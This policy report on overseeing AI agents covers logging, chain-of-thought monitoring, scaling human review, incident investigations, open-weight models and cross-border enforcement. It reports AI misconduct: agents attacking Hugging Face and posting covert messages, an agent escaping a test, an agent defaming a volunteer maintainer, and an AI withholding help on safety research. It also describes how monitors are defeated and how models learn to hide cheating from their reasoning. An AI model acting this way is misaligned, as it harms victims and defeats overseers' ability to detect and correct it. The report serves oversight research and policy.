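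Keeping full logs for years would create a store of private conversations and passwords that thieves would want. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping full logs for a default period and extending that period after an incident, or in advance for agents that handle money or do other risky work. The incident report could contain a redacted log, with the full version available to investigators on request.

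### What the chain of thought reveals

An agent's reasoning is often the best evidence of its motive. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions, which is how it looked from the outside. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

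An agent's written reasoning can also expose misconduct before it succeeds. In its June progress report, METR (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent to test the company's monitoring software. The researcher defeated the monitors with modest effort, but monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the misconduct almost immediately. METR infers that current models would find it very hard to defeat monitors that can read their reasoning. This inference depends on agents writing down their plans much as a person makes notes, and it would weaken if models learned to plan more without writing.

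There is some reason to expect agents to write out their reasoning, because models cannot solve certain tasks without setting out the steps. But the written reasoning does not always match what produces the action. In OpenAI's November study of GPT-6 Astra, a monitor looking for written decisions to withhold help would have accounted for only about 6 percent of the shortfall on safety research that open refusals did not explain. A monitor looking for even brief ethical doubts would have accounted for 85 percent of it. The reasoning contained clues, but a monitor that flagged every ethical doubt would also flag a great deal of honest work.

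Training can make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for reasoning about cheating. Under strong penalties, models can learn to keep cheating without stating the intention in their reasoning, because training still rewards the result. Training away incriminating reasoning, an obvious response for a developer that finds it, may therefore remove the evidence and leave the misconduct in place. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the scores of safety monitors out of any training signal.

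Reasoning could also become unreadable without anyone intending it. Today's models reason in ordinary language largely because they learned from human text, and training for speed and performance may lead them to use something more compact. Reid and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because a developer that gives up some speed or performance to keep reasoning readable gains little if its competitors do not. TechSpot reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI in September whether changes to Astra made its behaviour harder to monitor. It would be useful to require developers to disclose how they train or penalise the chain of thought, because an overseer cannot tell from a clean transcript whether the agent had nothing to hide.

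### Victims and service providers

A victim's records are valuable because they show the damage directly and weren't written by the agent's developer or operator. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders, according to TechSpot. But such records rarely show who instructed the agent or what it was trying to achieve. A victim may not even know that the intruder was an AI agent, and someone an agent overcharges by a dollar may never notice.

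Companies whose services an agent uses also hold evidence. In a letter to OpenAI, Blumenthal (2026) asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. The websites' owners had the messages, but they probably had no reason to recognise them and no obvious office to send them to. An agent identifier would help such companies trace what they see to an agent and its operator, and a public reporting channel would give them somewhere to report it. Users can supply other missing evidence, since they may be the only ones who know which accounts they let an agent into.

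### Staff, auditors and computing bills

Employees are often the only source on what a company knew and when. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI staff member who told Time that "related incidents have been happening for a while". A remark like that can give an investigator reason to ask for logs that the company did not offer. But employees risk their jobs by speaking, may know only their own team's work, and can be wrong. They may also fail to recognise how serious a problem is, as the OpenAI staff who handled the June 27 alert did.

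Auditors can examine a company's controls before anything goes wrong. IAPP warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. An auditor should ask who the reviewer is, what triggers an intervention, and what happened, according to the records, when the system behaved abnormally. Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers more directly by planting known failures among the items they review and counting how many they catch. If the reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted failures, a report that they approved every action is weak evidence that the actions were safe.

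An audit can cover only what the auditor has access to. METR's pilot assessment in early 2026 covered four developers, but all four had agreed to take part. In July, six members of the House of Representatives proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit to security audits by firms accredited by the Department of Commerce, according to Reuters (2026). Illinois will require audits of safety compliance. Even a compulsory audit describes a company at one point in time, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the auditor publishes.

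Computing records are hard for an agent to explain away. They show how much computing someone bought, when, and on whose account. If an operator reports 10,000 agent runs in a month but its cloud bill would cover 50,000, an overseer has reason to ask about the difference. The gap wouldn't prove the report false, because one run may last a minute and another several days. Cloud bills also don't show what the agents did, and they don't cover work on an operator's own machines. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents ran commands in computing space that a customer of another company, Modal, was using, so that activity would not have appeared in OpenAI's own computing records.

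### Reading a million runs a day

Most of this evidence is useful only if somebody reads it. If an operator's agents complete a million runs a day, a 1 percent sample is 10,000 runs. At ten minutes each, reading one day's sample would take 1,667 hours, nearly a year's work for one person. The operator would need a permanent staff of about 340 to keep up.

Ten minutes is also optimistic. Many of the transcripts METR examined were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, and someone reading 250 words a minute would get through a third of 1 percent of that in ten minutes.

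A random sample can estimate how common misconduct is, but it is poor at finding rare cases. If 1 run in 1,000 involves misconduct, a 1 percent sample will contain about ten of the day's 1,000 cases. It will probably miss much rarer events entirely. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the three incidents Anthropic found among 141,006 test runs were spread over six runs. A 1 percent sample would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of those six.

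AI systems can read every run and pass the suspicious ones to people. The table is based on the assumptions that there are 1,000 bad runs a day and that people correctly judge every run they read. The error rates are invented for illustration.

| Method | Runs people read | Human hours a day | Bad runs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read a random 1% | 10,000 | 1,667 | 10 |
| AI reads everything and flags 95% of bad runs and 0.5% of clean ones | 5,945 | 991 | 950 |
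| The same, but the AI flags only 10% of bad runs | 5,095 | 849 | 100 |

With a good AI reader, people would find 95 times as many cases in 40 percent less time. But the operator could easily mistake a poor reader for a good one, because a poor reader flags only 14 percent fewer runs even though it misses 900 cases. To tell them apart, people could read 1 percent of the runs the AI passed as clean. They would find about nine missed cases if the reader was poor and usually none or one if it was good. That check would take more than 1,650 hours, about as long as reading the original sample, although the operator could spread it over several weeks.

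Planting known cases takes less work. If testers mixed 200 old examples of misconduct into the runs, the good reader would flag about 190 and the bad one about 20. The test is reliable only while the AI reader treats the planted cases like any others, and a reader that could mislead people might also be able to recognise a test.

METR's experience suggests that ordinary errors are the more immediate problem. Its AI readers overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart and invented differences between two datasets. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One reader did not make clear that a disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. Another later excused the change because other agents on the message board had approved it. The readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

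Using a different company's model as a second reader should help. If each reader independently missed 5 percent of bad runs, together they would miss two or three of the 1,000 bad runs instead of 50. In practice their errors would overlap, and Reid and colleagues warn that models with similar training share blind spots. The second reader would also nearly double the false alarms.

Human reviewers also get worse when overloaded. They come to trust the machine's judgment and approve items by reflex. Reid and colleagues would set a maximum number of reviews per person, and slow or pause low-priority agents when the queue exceeds that limit. The rule is unwelcome commercially because it ties the number of agents a company can run to the number it can supervise, but it prevents a company from claiming human oversight that its staff have no time to carry out.

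### Who should investigate

Screening can find an incident, but explaining it takes much longer. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used about $300 of computing per transcript, and METR still considers its answers preliminary.

In July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies record incidents systematically and open deeper inquiries into the worst ones. Independent researchers would lead these inquiries or at least review them in depth. According to The Decoder, such an inquiry would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents had deceived people or would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would address it. The researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training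 data. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so the basic facts could be published sooner after a narrower first inquiry.

Running the models matters because a record of what a model did does not establish why it did it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that when researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour by models, they have mostly found benign explanations. Investigators can test an explanation by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour recurs. METR could not do this with the model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and closed it to research. That was a reasonable security measure, but an overseer should be able to require a company to preserve such a model and let investigators test it under secure conditions.

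Several critics have compared the inquiry with plane crash investigations. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation as OpenAI had limited METR's (Fortune, 2026). Arnold and Llerena, quoted in Common Dreams, argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. California's attorney general has since used a subpoena to get information from OpenAI, but a prosecutor's job is to establish who broke the law, and an incident may be caused by a training method that no law forbids.

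The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. An AI board on this model would have to choose which incidents to investigate. METR's assessment of early 2026 documented 44 incidents, and even at one month each, a single team would need almost four years to investigate them all.

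Companies may disclose less if they expect an inquiry to follow. METR's worry about deterring future invitations shows how voluntary access can soften an investigation. A board with legal powers would not need an invitation, but it could not obtain records that a company had never made, and the prospect of an inquiry gives cautious legal departments a reason to want fewer records. The power to investigate therefore needs to be paired with a legal duty to keep logs, with penalties for companies that don't. For minor incidents and near-misses, where an overseer mostly wants companies to volunteer what they know, confidential reports would probably produce more information than compulsory inquiries.

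## Agents built on openly released models

An overseer can demand an activity log only from someone it can find. A company that hosts a model can record what an agent does, even if the agent's operator would prefer it didn't. If the operator instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private machine, the operator may have the only full record and can delete it.

### A hosted agent and a self-run one

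Suppose the online shop's owner builds two agents with the same instructions and tools. One uses Claude through Anthropic's servers, and the other uses a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Customers could not tell them apart, but an overseer would have much less control over the agent using the downloaded copy.

| Part of the regime | Hosted agent | Self-run agent |
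|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer registers the model and can ask each operator for a name | The developer can register the release, but only the owner knows that this copy exists |
| Logging | The host and the owner can each keep a log | The owner keeps the only full log, if there is one |
| Incident detection | The host can scan all its customers' agents for misconduct | The owner or a victim has to notice |
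| Suspension | The host can close the account | The owner has to switch the agent off, or other firms have to refuse to deal with it |
| Recall | The developer can withdraw or retrain the model for everyone | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies keep working |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that releasing a model's weights permanently removes the provider's ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. It also counts this permanence among the benefits of open release, because a business can build on a model that no provider can change or discontinue. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) concluded in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who host an open-weight model themselves can also circumvent its safeguards, however robust these are.

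Lawmakers still tend to write rules for hosted models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A developer could do this for models on its own servers, but not for copies running on someone else's.

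### Registering the release

A government could require developers to register a model before publishing its weights, since publication is a single event with a known date and usually a known developer. The developer could file its test results and a digital fingerprint of the files, which officials could use to recognise exact copies. But changing even one parameter would produce a different fingerprint. Only the people running a modified copy can report what they have changed or what the resulting agents do.

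Open models were much smaller than GPT-4 when Hadfield left undecided whether businesses should have to check the models they download. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) identifies Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, as the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4, with 2.8 trillion parameters to GPT-4's 1.8 trillion. There is now a good case for requiring businesses to check. Firms with auditors would probably comply, but hobbyists would be much harder to reach.

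The US government has a voluntary process for reviewing models before release, but as of August it reportedly did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### How long closed developers' duties cover the best agents

The most capable models are mostly closed, and US state laws require their developers to file reports. How much these requirements achieve depends partly on how soon an open model can do the same work.

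The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score on a fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, which it matched. Most other major open models were two to six months behind when they came out. On December 3, 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

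Other measurements give a longer gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may better reflect real ability, because developers can tune a model to public benchmark questions.

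The gap also changes with each release. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the model reached Moonshot's paid service in October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the widely used Artificial Analysis index. In AISI's tests of cyber skills, open models trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by four to seven months in mid-2026, which suggests the gap is narrowing.

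As long as the best models stay closed, a duty on their developers will cover the most capable agents. But within a few months, people can build equally capable agents on open models, which the duty doesn't cover. With a four-month gap between closed and open models, a developer that reports to California every three months would file only one or two reports after releasing a model before anyone could download one about as good. Those reports would still help officials forecast what open agents will be able to do. If closed agents started breaking out of test environments, officials would have a few months to warn hospitals and software firms before comparable agents could run outside any company's control.

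Someone who can download a model may lack the hardware to run it. According to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far too much for one consumer graphics card. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scored about 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored about 23 points below. But in 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware caught up to frontier performance within a year.

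### Where Europe's open-source exemption ends

The EU's AI Act partly exempts open-source general-purpose models. Their developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

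The exemption ends once a model passes the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. The developer then has to report serious incidents, even though it may be unable to see how people use the copies.

Some leading open models have stayed below this threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a little over half the European threshold and about 6 percent of the one in California and New York. The Commission can also designate a model below the European threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

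Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably above the European threshold but below the American one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token of training text. The model has about 104 billion parameters active at a time, so it would cross the European threshold at around 16 trillion tokens and the American one at around 160 trillion. Training on 16 trillion tokens is plausible for a model of this size.

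Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence might disqualify it from the exemption anyway. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, companies that sell access to the model and have revenue above $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do not treat licences with such restrictions as open source.

The rules cover even less of what happens after release. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than ordinary retraining uses. The Act separately exempts open-source AI systems, such as free agent software, unless their use is high-risk, prohibited or subject to a transparency duty.

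*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) points out that the Act requires only model providers to address the risk of misuse, while agent providers face general cybersecurity requirements. If an agent runs on an open model below the systemic-risk threshold, nobody seems to have a specific duty to prevent its misuse.

### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires that a human understand any new code. The agent then researched Shambaugh's past work and published a 1,100-word article that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details.

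The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that *Agents Unleashed* describes as a framework for running agents on a local computer or a cloud virtual machine. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that no central company could shut such agents down and that it was impossible in practice to find out whose computer an agent was running on.

The operator eventually came forward, but anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* dates this to mid-February and reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment". The operator published an account on the agent's own blog, which is good evidence that they controlled the agent but does not identify them. The victim, Shambaugh, had found some clues to the operator's location but did not publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. Shambaugh learned how the agent was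 set up because the operator volunteered the information, and the operator has still not been publicly named.

The operator had supervised the agent mainly with replies of five to ten words, often telling it to answer people without asking first. After the article appeared, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days. Shambaugh then asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its activity stopped on GitHub, the code-sharing site it had used.

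How far the agent acted on its own is uncertain. Shambaugh found that it had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the article eight hours in, which suggests automation. He estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the article without instructions, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. A full activity log could probably settle the question, but outsiders can see only the agent's public activity on GitHub. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reprints Shambaugh's post, so it adds no independent evidence.

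The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. Even if all the models had been closed, an investigator would have needed to know which companies to ask and then combine their logs. If the agent had used only a downloaded model, there would have been no provider to ask. The AI Act would probably not have helped, because its duties on operators exclude personal, non-professional use.

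### Who else could trace or stop a self-run agent

The original developer has the most influence just before release. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and according to Metro Libre the final model solved 81 percent of problems on one hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for an unrestricted version. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of this unusually frank for a product launch. Moonshot offered the model through its own service for 12 days before releasing the weights, and a government could use such a period to run its own tests. Checks at this stage can catch a dangerous skill, but not flaws that people discover later or skills that someone adds by further training. They would also have missed the attack on Shambaugh, since any capable model can write an insulting article.

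Download sites such as Hugging Face could refuse to host unregistered models, remove recalled ones and warn everyone who had downloaded a flawed version. This would reach careful users, but people can share copies directly or through other sites. Download records would also be weak evidence of who carried out an attack. If 100,000 accounts had downloaded a model and someone used a copy to attack a company, investigators would have 100,000 accounts to check, and the attacker might have got the copy from someone else.

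Cloud providers are better placed to identify who is running an agent while the strongest open models need a data centre. Tom's Hardware cites a recommended setup of 64 or more AI chips for Kimi K3, and few people own that many. A provider that checked its customers' identities could tell investigators who was renting them. If open models arrive after about four months and similar ability reaches home computers within a year, this check would be most useful for up to eight months in between. It would miss smaller models, privately owned chips and stolen accounts. The provider would know who was paying, but not necessarily what the agent was doing. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers, but its AI reporting duty covered training large models, not running agents.

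Payment firms could trace an agent that buys stock or collects money from victims, and could freeze its account. These firms would miss harm that involves no payment, such as harm from an article on a free website. The operator of MJ Rathbun may well have paid for some of the models it used, but no payment firm would have had reason to connect those payments with the agent's attack on a programmer.

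Online services could refuse agents that don't identify themselves. This applies the counterparty check, and it works whichever model an agent runs on. *Agents of Chaos* notes that NIST made agent identity a priority in a standards initiative announced in February 2026. Shambaugh wants rules that make operators traceable and liable, and wants platforms to be responsible for enforcing them. In this case GitHub hosted both the agent's code and its blog, so it could have required an accountable operator before either went online. Matplotlib kept the code out under its own rule but had no power over the blog.

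A service would still miss an agent that passed for a person. To catch it, the service would have to ask all users to prove who they are, which would be a serious burden on people who have good reasons to write anonymously. It would make more sense to require identification for actions such as submitting code to widely used software, and to let victims of anonymous attacks seek the account holder's identity through a court.

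For everyday harm like the attack on Shambaugh, online services look like the most useful point of control, because the agent acts on their platforms. Cloud providers may matter more for agents that are dangerous because of their capabilities, since an operator must obtain computing power before the agent can act.

### Agents without an operator

Most of these checks are meant to lead to a person, so they would be much less useful against an agent that could obtain its own computing power and keep itself running.

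The evidence so far covers parts of this. In AISI's 2025 RepliBench tests, models could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies of themselves running reliably. In a more recent test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, an open model copied itself across a network of easily breached computers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the OpenAI agents ran most of their attack on Hugging Face from another company's hijacked code sandbox, but they still depended on OpenAI to run the model.

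Open models are also getting better at the hacking that an agent might use to steal computing power. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, but stalled well before the end. Epoch AI reported in October that the newer GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

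An agent that stayed within the law would need an income to pay for its computing. Tom's Hardware puts the minimum for running Kimi K3 at eight high-end chips. If each chip rented for $4 an hour, that would cost $768 a day. Most of the agents in Andon Labs' business contest have had little success making a profit. A smaller model would be much cheaper to run but probably worse at earning money.

None of these results shows an agent finding computing power, paying for or stealing it, and running for months without human help. The 2025 finding on identity checks is encouraging for cloud controls, but it is more than a year old and models have improved a great deal since. If such an agent did appear, an overseer would have to rely on companies to notice it and cut it off.

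### The case for open release

Although open weights make it harder to check what agents do, they make developers' claims easier to test. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and published its assessment 22 days after the model's release. The developer, Z.ai, had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On CAISI's own private software engineering test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. By contrast, METR could not rerun the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

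Researchers also need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and AISI says some of its own safety research depends on them. Dietz and colleagues' work on an honest persona is one example.

Competition from open models has also helped to lower prices. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* describes a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, which found that the cost of performance comparable to GPT-4 fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. Mozilla credited open models with much of the fall. It campaigns for open models and so is not a neutral source, but cheap alternatives make it harder for a few companies to set the terms on which everyone else uses AI.

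In July 2026, after the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter opposing restrictions on open models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed it, including Google and OpenAI, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a breach of its own systems that closed models had caused. Its security team first asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyse the attack logs, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack code. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to reconstruct the timeline of the attack. The logs, which included stolen credentials, never left the company. The resulting timeline is some of the best independent evidence about the incident.

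Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, told The Next Web that this is overstated, because attackers can change tactics within a week and hospitals cannot adapt as quickly. Defenders do benefit, but this may not require releasing the most dangerous capabilities to everyone, since developers could give vetted security teams access to closed models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to such a programme, although a small company that had never applied would still have to get approval in the middle of an attack.

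## Agents that act across many jurisdictions

The company that hosts a model usually has some record of what an agent did, but an overseer in another country may have no way to get it. Most reporting laws require a company to inform the government that made the law. An agent can act in one country on instructions from a second, using computers in a third, so each government may receive only some of the information or none of it.

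### A break-in involving four countries

Suppose the online shop belongs to a company in Brazil. Its agent uses a model hosted by a large developer in California, and the agent's software runs on rented servers in Ireland. On Monday, March 1, 2027, while looking for cheaper candles, the agent guesses an administrator's password at a Japanese wholesaler. It copies a price list and the details of 3,000 customers, then crashes the ordering system for two days. The wholesaler notices the intrusion on March 3 and loses the equivalent of $2 million, but nobody is hurt.

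The table lists the main laws that might require one of these companies to report.

| Company | Law | Recipient and deadline | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler, Japan | Data protection law | Personal Information Protection Commission, within about five days, with a full report within 60 | Yes, because an intruder took personal data |
| Operator, Brazil | Data protection law | National data protection authority, within three working days | Probably not, because the data belonged to another company's customers |
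| Hosting company, Ireland | EU cybersecurity rules | National cyber authorities, within 24 hours, with more detail within 72 | No, because its own service worked normally |
| Developer, California | California and New York AI laws | State offices, within 15 days and 72 hours | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and the loss was far below $1 billion |
| Developer, California | EU AI Act, if it sells a model with systemic risk in the EU | EU AI Office, "without undue delay" | Perhaps, if $2 million counts as serious harm to property |

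Only the wholesaler clearly has to report, and it knows the least about the cause. By March 8 it must tell the Japanese commission that someone using an Irish internet address took customer records, but it may not know that the intruder was an AI agent. Otsuka and colleagues point out that Japan's AI Promotion Act imposes no obligations or penalties, so it doesn't require anyone to report the agent's involvement.

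The other facts are spread across three countries. The hosting company knows who rented the server. The operator knows what it told the agent to do and may have an activity log. The developer may have the model's inputs and outputs, which could show why the agent guessed a password. An investigator would need the operator's name, the agent's instructions and details of the damage to establish who was responsible, but no authority would automatically receive all three. A case like this is plausible, since California alleges that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites.

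A small change to the facts would have led to too many reports instead of too few. If the agent had also published the shop's own customer list, with names from Brazil, Japan and five EU countries, the operator would probably have had to notify seven data protection authorities, because a company with no office in the EU must notify the authority in each member state where affected customers live. The operator would have had three working days to notify Brazil's authority, 72 hours for the EU authorities and about five days for Japan's. All seven would have learned about the leak, but through reports that weren't designed to explain what an AI agent had done.

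### Why several states can claim the same case

A state can generally regulate what happens on its territory and what its own companies do abroad. Many states also claim authority over foreign companies that sell to their residents, and over conduct abroad that causes substantial harm at home. In the example, the United States could regulate the developer, and Brazil could regulate the operator, because those companies are based there. Ireland could regulate the servers, and Japan could prosecute the break-in because the damage occurred there.

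Some laws apply regardless of where the company is located. Two California AI laws, SB 1001 and SB 942, depend on where users are, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). SB 1001 covers communications with people in California, and SB 942 covers AI systems that are publicly accessible there and have more than a million monthly users. The Brazilian shop could therefore be subject to SB 1001 without having an office or server in the state.

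Criminal law is also extending further abroad. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how the United Kingdom has widened companies' liability for failing to prevent fraud, bribery and money laundering outside the country, and predicts that the same approach will cover offences that agents help to commit. A duty to prevent crime could make companies more likely to report, because they would want evidence that they had monitored their agents.

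Even where these claims overlap, regulators may receive different information. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the EU treats an AI system as a product and checks it before sale, while US authorities mostly act against harmful conduct afterwards. European officials might therefore have records on a system that has caused no harm, while American officials might have evidence of harm but no earlier records on the system that caused it.

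### Output used in the Union

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are. It also covers providers and operators outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". *Recital 22* gives the example of a European company that, without this second rule, could avoid the Act by hiring a foreign firm to run a high-risk system and send back the results.

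The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article requires only that the output is used there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) calls the difference slight but material. Suppose the shop's owner wants to sell only in Brazil, but the agent sends an offer to a café in Lisbon, which accepts it. The article's wording would cover the owner, but the owner could cite the recital to claim that the Act doesn't apply. Only the article is binding, so the owner's argument looks weaker, though a court could use the recital to interpret the article.

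Harmful actions by agents fit the wording less well. The Act's definition of an AI system lists decisions that influence virtual environments among a system's outputs, so breaking into a server could count as output. But it would be odd to say that the victim had "used" that output. If the agent attacked a French wholesaler, the operator could argue that nobody in the EU had used the agent's output.

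Even an operator within the Act's scope may have little to report, because running an ordinary shop is not a high-risk use. If the Brazilian company used an agent to recruit staff for an office in Lisbon, the high-risk rules would apply from December 2027. The provider would report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it occurred. If the incident occurred in Japan, the provider would have no obvious authority to report it to.

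The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If an agent escaped from a closed test, as an OpenAI agent did in July, and then went on to damage a European server, its developer could cite the exclusion. A regulator could answer that the test became a real-world one when the agent reached the internet, though the developer would not have intended to run one.

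### Getting records and stopping the agent

A state that applies its law to a foreign company cannot necessarily enforce it. Japanese police have no power to search a server in Ireland or seize a log in Brazil. They would normally ask that country's government for help. EU data protection law generally prevents an Irish hosting company from giving personal data directly to a foreign court unless an international agreement covers the request.

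Each request might reveal only which company to ask next. Irish records would lead to the Brazilian operator, whose records would lead to the Californian developer. A US presidential review group found in 2013 that foreign requests for electronic records held in the United States took about ten months on average. If each of three requests took that long, the police would reach the developer's records after two and a half years. A log that the developer deleted after 30 days would have been gone for most of that time. Police can make a quicker request to preserve data, but they first have to know who holds it.

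Who owns the servers can matter more than where they are. If the Irish data centre belonged to an American cloud company, US authorities could use the CLOUD Act of 2018 to demand records the company controlled, even though they were stored in Ireland. Japan would still need American help to obtain records this way.

The EU has made its rules easier to enforce against foreign developers. A developer outside the EU that sells a general-purpose model there must normally appoint a representative in the EU, and it has European revenue to lose. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the latest amendments give the AI Office a larger role in enforcement. But a foreign operator does not need a representative. If the Brazilian shop had no assets in Europe and ignored a fine, a European regulator would struggle to collect it.

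The United States and Ireland have the most direct leverage over the agent, although the harm occurred in Japan. The developer could close the operator's account, and the hosting company could switch off the server. The Japanese government could ask either company to act, but neither would have to obey a Japanese order unless it had a presence in Japan or a court in its home country enforced the order.

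### One letter from Washington

A government with authority over the developer can stop agents almost everywhere, as the United States showed in June 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that it had to disable both models for all customers because it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that, according to Amazon's cloud unit, Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

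The order was a letter requiring an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two unusual steps in the letter's reasoning. The Commerce Department treated a model as controlled technology, which it had previously done only with models' weights or source code. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The letter relied partly on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it required a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

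Such letters normally stay private and deal with particular buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. The government did not publish this one when it sent it. An operator in Brazil could have lost a working agent without knowing exactly what danger the government had found or how to appeal. One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

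The government first relaxed the controls on June 26, when it allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, 18 days after the order, according to Aaj News' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

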